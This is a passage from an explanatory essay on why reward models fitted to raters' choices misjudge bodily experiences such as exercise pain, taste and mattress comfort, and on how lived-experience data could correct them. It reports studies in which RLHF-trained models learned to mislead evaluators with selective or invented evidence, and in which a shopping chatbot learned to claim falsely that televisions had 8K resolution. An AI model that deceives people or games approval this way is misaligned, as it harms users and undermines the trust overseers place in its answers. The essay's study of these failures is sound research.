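As a remedy, the researchers proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on Anthropic's published data, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. The predicted ranges were wider for the mixed data than for either half, so the method detected that raters were applying different standards. The researchers then scored answers by the bottom of the range. An ordinary reward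 model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best version using the bottom of the range did so on 13%, with only slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

For exercise programs, such a model could predict that people disagree about B, but only if raters with bad knees realized from the description that B would be a problem. It still could not predict whether B would hurt a particular user unless the prompt mentioned her knees and the data recorded the condition of the raters' knees.

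### Labels written by models

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model pick instead. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to make all the picks in their experiments. They fitted smaller reward models to those picks, then used the large model again to measure how much the results had improved. This is a sensible way to study how gains depend on the number of comparisons, but any mistake the large model made about sore knees would have counted as correct in both training and the final evaluation.

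A model could realistically pick as well as a person, or better. It may have learned from many accounts by people who did similar programs, while a human rater may rely on her imagination, and other people's reports often predict an experience better than imagining it does. If the model estimated costs of 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B, it would value A at 4.5 and B at 3.5 and correctly prefer A.

Even so, the picks add no evidence about bodies beyond what was already in the descriptions or the labeling model, because nobody did the exercises to produce them. A million picks instead of a thousand would record the model's estimates more exactly, but its estimate for B would stay at 3.5 whether the true value was 4 or 9. Agreement among several models is not much stronger evidence, because they have probably learned from much of the same text.

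### Tests of parts of the process

No published study seems to have trained a reward model on readers' choices between described bodily experiences and then compared its scores with the judgments of people who have had them. The bias in the exercise example is therefore inferred from the mathematics and from research on people's mispredictions. Several experiments have tested other weak points in the process.

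Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people's choices depend on how they have learned to compare options. Participants watched a vehicle move across a grid and learned that each move lost one point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. They then compared pairs of short path segments. Some had learned to add up the points within each segment, and others to judge how far each segment departed from the best possible route. These methods can give different answers, because the vehicle may collect a coin while moving away from the goal.

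Both kinds of teaching clearly moved people's picks toward the method taught, though each group had only ten people, who compared 50 pairs each. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. People who read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" attended slightly but significantly more to the points within the segment than people who read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. Reward models fitted to the picks were better when people had been taught to judge departures from the best route, and comparatively poor when they had been taught to add up points.

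This evidence did not involve anyone's body, so it bears only indirectly on bodily judgments. It suggests that asking the same raters "Which program would feel better this week?" or "Which program is the wiser choice?" might produce different reward models. The raters would not learn from either question how much program B hurts.

Some raters may not have a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer when asked to rate something they have never considered. Using two datasets of human feedback, they found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

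These judgments were about text, not physical experiences, but someone who has never done a squat may well be making up her preference between two squat programs. Consistency checks would catch some such raters, but not the readers in the exercise example, who assume a cost of 2 every time. Those readers could repeat their answer next month, in different words, and still be wrong about B.

*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three reward models that score videos of a robot by how well it carries out a written instruction. The researchers compared the scores with people's judgments of the same behavior. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used tools, which is not much better than guessing.

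The reward models often scored failures as progress. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores. The researchers attribute this to training data that contained mostly successes, from which the models learned what progress looks like but not what a bad result looks like.

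One of the models, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, then received examples of failures. Written descriptions of what had gone wrong, such as "the robot drops the object", barely helped. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about eight percentage points on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures improved it by about ten points on pouring and tool use.

The reward models' lack of touch cannot fully explain why they failed, because, as Tian and colleagues point out, people judged the robots well without feeling any of the forces involved. The study concerns how well a robot did a job, not how anything felt to a person, but it is relevant to bodily judgments because it shows that a reward model trained on too few bad outcomes can miss one even when the evidence is in its input. A reward model trained mainly on cheerful accounts of exercise might have the same problem.

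A fourth line of evidence concerns how chatbots write. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) compared short stories that people and 19 models wrote in response to the same 1,000 prompts. They measured sensory language with the Lancaster norms and ratings of how concrete words are. Most models from the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families used less sensory language than people on nearly every measure, while Google's Gemini models used more than people on most measures.

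To see whether human feedback might explain why some models use little sensory language, the researchers examined 44,848 pairs of answers in Anthropic's published data. The answers that raters rejected contained more language about sight, touch, smell and most kinds of movement than the answers they picked, but did not differ significantly for taste or hearing. In most of the models that used little sensory language, the shortfall was greatest on the measures where the rejected answers had the most.

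This suggests but does not prove that instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, discourages sensory language. The researchers did not compare the same model before and after tuning, and the Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The raters were also judging helpfulness and harmlessness, so they may have rejected answers with sensory words for other reasons.

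The result differs again for sensations inside the body, where the answers that raters picked contained *more* interoceptive language. Since the norms count emotions as interoceptive, this may only mean that raters liked sympathetic answers. The study measures how often models use sensory words, not whether they can judge what an experience is like. The researchers also found information about most kinds of sensory language in the internal representations of five smaller models. A chatbot that seldom mentions aching legs may still contain the information that a program causes them, but a rater who sees only its answer will be less likely to think of them.

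### When reading is the experience

Most chatbot answers are text that somebody wants to read, and raters can judge some of them, such as a poem, a joke or a bedtime story, just by reading them. The rater has the experience she is judging, so if a joke bores her, her rating reflects that. The same is largely true when she judges whether an explanation is clear or a letter sounds too stiff. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise accept that many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

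Even here, the rater may differ from the person who asked. If a ten-year-old asks how vaccines work, a nurse's rating of the explanation's clarity may not be a good guide to whether the child will understand it.

The objection is weaker when the value of an answer depends on whether it is true. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, using rewards based on or resembling human approval. After this training, evaluators with a few minutes per answer approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. On questions about passages, evaluators in one version of the experiment approved 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

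These were small models by 2026 standards, and the evaluators were short of time. But they had everything they needed to find the mistakes, either in the passage or by running the code. A rater comparing two exercise routines can't learn how her back would feel after doing either one, however long she studies the descriptions.

The objection fails for advice whose results people experience physically. A rater can see that a recipe is well organized, but she can't taste that the sauce is too salty. She may prefer an answer that describes a medicine's side effects as "usually mild", while the patient who takes it is too dizzy to drive. A rater in an air-conditioned office may prefer a day in Rome with eight sights to a day with four, but a tourist who has walked to five of the eight in the heat may disagree.

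Some raters can judge such advice well by reading it. A physiotherapist who has watched hundreds of people do program B would not assume a cost of 2, and most people know without trying it that a marathon is harder on the legs than a stroll. The reward model's error is only as large as the difference between what raters expect and what people experience. It should be small for common experiences that vary little between people, and large for experiences that are unfamiliar or depend on a person's particular body.

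Many answers have some qualities that a rater can judge from the text and others that she can't. If someone with back pain asks for a stretch, a rater can judge whether the instructions are easy to follow and the tone is kind, but she probably can't judge whether the stretch will hurt a back she knows nothing about. A reward model fitted to her picks would combine these qualities into a single score, and the chatbot could raise that score by explaining a painful stretch more clearly.

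## Adding measurements and reports from lived experience

Someone who has done a stretch every morning for a week knows whether it hurt her back, which a rater cannot learn by reading the instructions. Developers could collect reports like hers, along with physical measurements, and use them to correct or replace raters' choices.

| Source | What goes in | What it corrects | What it still misses |
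|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after use | A score from people who did the stretch | Wrong guesses about discomfort | Moments people forget, and people who gave up |
| Repeated reports in daily life | Short ratings at several times each day | Errors of memory | Moments when people feel too ill or busy to answer |
| Panels with the relevant body or illness | Ratings from people with bad backs | Averages that mostly reflect healthy backs | Differences within the group |
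| Physical sensors | Movement, pressure, heart rate or gases in the air | Facts that nobody wrote down | How the measured state feels |
| Records of what people did next | Whether they repeated the stretch or took a painkiller | Polite or careless ratings | Their reasons |

Using two sources together can reveal an error in one of them. Suppose 100 people start an exercise program. Forty quit with sore knees and would have rated it 2 out of 10, while the 60 who finish rate it 7. A developer who surveys only the finishers gets an average of 7, but the average for all 100 people would be 5. A record of who quit would show that the survey missed 40 people.

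### Feedback after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when evaluators learn the outcome before they give feedback. They trained small Llama models as chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and judged which of two conversations was better. In the standard version, it judged the conversations immediately after choosing. In the other version, it first learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement.

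As chatbots trained on immediate feedback, the shopper's satisfaction rose, but the real value of its choices fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

Two hundred people then tried the shopping chatbots. Each person rated the service right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it. A choice was worth 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise it was worth the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

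| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The purchases were imaginary, though, and the feedback used in training came from a model instead of people.

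The method works by changing whose prediction counts. A reader who judges description *d* averages over the outcomes she expects, *b*(*s* | *d*), so a chatbot can raise her estimate by writing a rosier description. Hindsight simulation replaces her expectations with a separate prediction *w* of what follows from choosing option *o*:

$$\sum_s w(s\mid o)\,v(s)$$

If the simulator never sees what the chatbot wrote, flattery cannot change *w*. The simulator may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by encouraging its mistakes.

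The value *v*(*s*) remains hard to judge for bodily experiences, because a simulated outcome is also a description. An evaluator can learn from it that an exercise program would leave her unable to climb stairs the next day, but she still has to imagine how bad that would feel. Healthy people who read a fair description of dialysis imagined it inaccurately. A television's resolution is easier to judge, because a shopper who wants 8K needs to know only whether the television has it. Simulation could similarly establish that a mattress fits the bed frame, but it would help much less in judging how a sore hip feels on it after a month.

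Real outcomes would correct both kinds of ignorance, but Liang and colleagues chose simulation because exposing people to real consequences is practically and ethically difficult.

### Reports from daily life

Researchers can also use ecological momentary assessment, which prompts people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment, as the handheld computers did in the dialysis study. *Beyond Her* (2026), which studies AI companions, relies on people's reports of their own emotions because emotional states show only weakly in written conversations.

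Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could predict such reports. Cancer survivors had answered three surveys a day for five weeks while their phones recorded movement, location, screen use and sleep. The model predicted four yes-or-no answers for each of 4,112 surveys from 50 people: whether good feelings were high for that person, whether bad feelings were, whether she wanted to change how she felt, and whether she was available for support. These accuracies average the four answers and weight "yes" and "no" cases equally, so guessing would give 50%:

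| Current information | How the model received it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data | Fixed summary | 51.5% |
| Phone data and diary entry | Fixed summary | 60.1% |
| Phone data | Model chose what to look up | 63.7% |
| Phone data and diary entry | Model chose what to look up | 72.5% |

An earlier system that used the diary without phone data reached 58.7%. The sensors can't be credited with the whole increase to 72.5%, since conventional classifiers using only phone data scored about 51%, barely better than guessing. Letting the model choose what to look up also allowed it to compare a day with the person's usual behavior and find her earlier answers on similar days. Those answers may have helped more than the sensors did, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

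The model's numerical predictions also overstated bad feelings, averaging 6.2 when people reported 3.2. The researchers tested the model only on surveys that people had completed. In some groups, mood predicts whether people will skip the next survey, so daily reports can miss some of the moments a developer most needs to know about.

### From identifying a smell to predicting a judgment

Sensors could record things that people rarely write about, such as the gases coming off a slice of mango. For *SmellNet*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2025) used cheap gas sensors to record 50 foods, including nuts, spices and fruits, in six ten-minute sessions each. Their best model, trained on five days of recordings with some help from a chemical database, identified the food correctly 63.3% of the time on the sixth day, compared with 2% for guessing.

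The model did worse on mixtures. The researchers asked it to estimate the proportions of up to 12 scents and counted an estimate as correct if it was within ten percentage points. A cook's next dish is usually a new combination, and the model scored only 16.0% on new combinations or proportions, compared with 50.2% on mixtures in its training data.

SmellNet contains no human ratings, so even perfect identification would not predict a human judgment. A sensor can distinguish mango from peach without showing which one people prefer or whether they find the two similar. *Artificial Intelligence and the Generative Science of Food Formulation* therefore calls for datasets that pair instrument readings with people's perceptions of the same foods.

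Pairing physical data with human ratings has produced encouraging results. Thomas and colleagues describe the Principal Odor Map, a 2023 model that learned from molecular structures and people's descriptions of how the molecules smell. On 400 new molecules, its predictions were closer to a panel's average than the median panelist's ratings were. Makri and colleagues report that an extension of this model to mixtures reached a correlation of 0.779 with people's similarity ratings. Both models also learned from human judgments, so molecular structure alone does not explain their success.

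The voice recordings of people with a hand in ice water are a cleaner example, because the same language model predicted pain much better once researchers gave it measurements of the voice. The measurements helped it predict how someone felt, not just identify a sound.

Other physical data could fill gaps in descriptions of food and perfume. *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) presents a model that accounts for the ratios of molecules, which a list of molecules leaves out. *Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization* (Tagkopoulos, Sfondilis and colleagues, 2026) adds the chemistry of preparation to predictions from ingredients, since the same flour and sugar taste different after baking.

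### Testing a new domain

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can predict how comfortable mattresses are from their descriptions. It recruits 200 people, and each sleeps on ten of 100 mattresses, spending a week on each. They rate their comfort from 0 to 10 every morning, so each mattress's average rating comes from 20 people.

The company first checks how reliable those averages are. It divides each mattress's sleepers into two groups of ten, and the groups' averages correlate at 0.60. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for all 20 sleepers, so the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. A single sleeper's ratings are much less informative, correlating with the average of the others at only about 0.31.

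The company then sets aside 50 mattresses and has the model rate them from their descriptions. The model's ratings have a correlation of 0.53 with the sleepers' average ratings. That is well above the figure for one sleeper and about the figure expected for a panel of four, but only 61% of the ceiling.

The remaining question is whether experience improves the predictions. The company fits versions of the model to the other 50 mattresses and tests each version on the 50 it set aside:

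| What the model receives | What the company fits it to | Correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Nothing | 0.53 | 61% |
| Description | Readers' guesses about comfort | 0.54 | 62% |
| Description | Sleepers' ratings | 0.60 | 69% |
| Description and pressure under the body | Sleepers' ratings | 0.70 | 81% |

The company needs the second row as a control to tell whether the third version improved because of the sleepers' experience or because any ratings would have taught the model how to use the scale. The fourth row shows what the pressure measurements add.

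A correlation of 0.60 on 50 mattresses has a standard error of about 0.09, so the company should not make much of the difference between 0.54 and 0.60. It could get more from the same data by copying TasteBench, whose researchers refitted their models 215 times, leaving out a different product each time. Testing on a separate group of people is a stricter check. *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods* (2026) describes models that predict how much people like burgers, which were fitted to one survey and tested on an earlier one without refitting. The models also include a baseline for each participant, so that a habit of giving high scores isn't mistaken for a difference between burgers.

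The mattress company should also score the model separately for people whose bodies make comfort harder to predict. If 40 of the 200 sleepers have sore hips, only about four of them will test each mattress. Even if they agree with one another as much as the other sleepers do, the ceiling for predicting their average is about 0.61. The company would need to recruit many more people with sore hips to tell whether a low score came from the model's errors or from having so few sleepers per mattress.

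### Costs, privacy and harm

The mattress test would cost $100,000 at $50 a week per sleeper, excluding the mattresses. Tasting food is quicker but still expensive. Thomas and colleagues cite prices of $2,100 for a 20-person university panel and $18,000 to $85,000 for a commercial consumer test. Using the data can be expensive too. PULSE processed about 88,000 tokens for each prediction, and the cost limited its test to 50 of the 399 eligible people.

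Lived experience is also more private than a choice between two answers. Phone data can reveal where someone goes and how well she sleeps, and a pressure sensor in a mattress could reveal whether she sleeps alone. Processing the data on the person's own device would reduce the risk. Companies have secrets too, so TasteBench hides the names of the foods and includes products that nobody had rated. The best performers had won public awards, and outsiders might otherwise have worked out which brands did badly.

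Collecting labels for pain and danger can harm the people who provide them. It would be hard to justify asking people with bad knees to do a punishing exercise program so that a reward model can learn how much it hurts. Researchers can instead ask people who are going to have the experience anyway, such as dental patients or marathon runners, or cause mild discomfort that participants can stop at any time. Both compromises limit what a model can learn, because marathon runners mostly have bodies that tolerate running, and mild discomfort may be a poor guide to severe pain.

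### Admitting uncertainty and asking

Without such data, a model could at least report low confidence, but this is useful only if its confidence is informative. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) calls a model well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right.

No published study seems to have tested whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy in judging taste, pain or physical effort. PULSE comes closest, since it concerned how people felt. Its predictions were right 66.9% of the time when the model's confidence was below 0.65, 74.1% from 0.65 to 0.80, and 82.5% above 0.80. The model's confidence therefore gave some indication of which predictions to trust, at least when the model had access to the person's history.

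Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found much worse results for ratings of text, such as how polite or emotional a passage is. They counted a model's rating as correct if it was close enough to people's, for instance within 10 points out of 100. They then grouped the ratings by stated confidence and calculated

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m|$$

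where $n_m$ is the number of ratings in group *m*. Of the eight models, GPT-5-mini ranked the texts most as people did, with a correlation of 0.605, but its calibration error was 0.466. Its confidence was therefore off by about 47 percentage points on average. The task was more demanding than PULSE's yes-or-no questions, which may account for some of the contrast. Still, a model that predicts people's judgments comparatively well can be a poor judge of its own errors.

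Discarding a model's unsure answers can make an estimate less accurate. In a test on statements about US monetary policy, GPT-5-nano's ratings gave an estimate of the link with inflation that was little more than half the correct size. Keeping only the ratings with confidence above 90 nearly halved the estimate again.

Developers can use human ratings to correct a model's confidence. In the same study, some corrections cut the calibration error to around 0.03, but largely by giving every answer nearly the same confidence. A model that judges 60% of mattresses correctly and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the company decide which mattresses need a real test. The company would want the model's errors to be larger where its confidence is low, so that people would need to sleep on only those mattresses.

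The missing information is often about the user, and asking her is cheaper than recruiting a panel. In PULSE, adding a short diary entry from the same moment raised the accuracy of predicting a person's good and bad feelings, which the phone could not record, by 12.5 percentage points. It raised accuracy by only one point for predicting whether the person was available.

Asking a question can also prevent the harm that averaging hides. In the exercise example with healthy and bad knees, recommending program B to everyone is two points worse on average than recommending A. Asking about knees first, and recommending B only to the 80% with healthy knees, is 0.8 points better than recommending A.

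The wording of the question matters because people mispredict their own experiences. A user can answer "Did squats hurt last time?" from memory, but to answer "Would you enjoy this program?" she has to make the kind of guess that misled the raters. If she has never done a squat, she can't answer either question reliably. The chatbot could suggest one easy session and ask her the next day how her knees feel.
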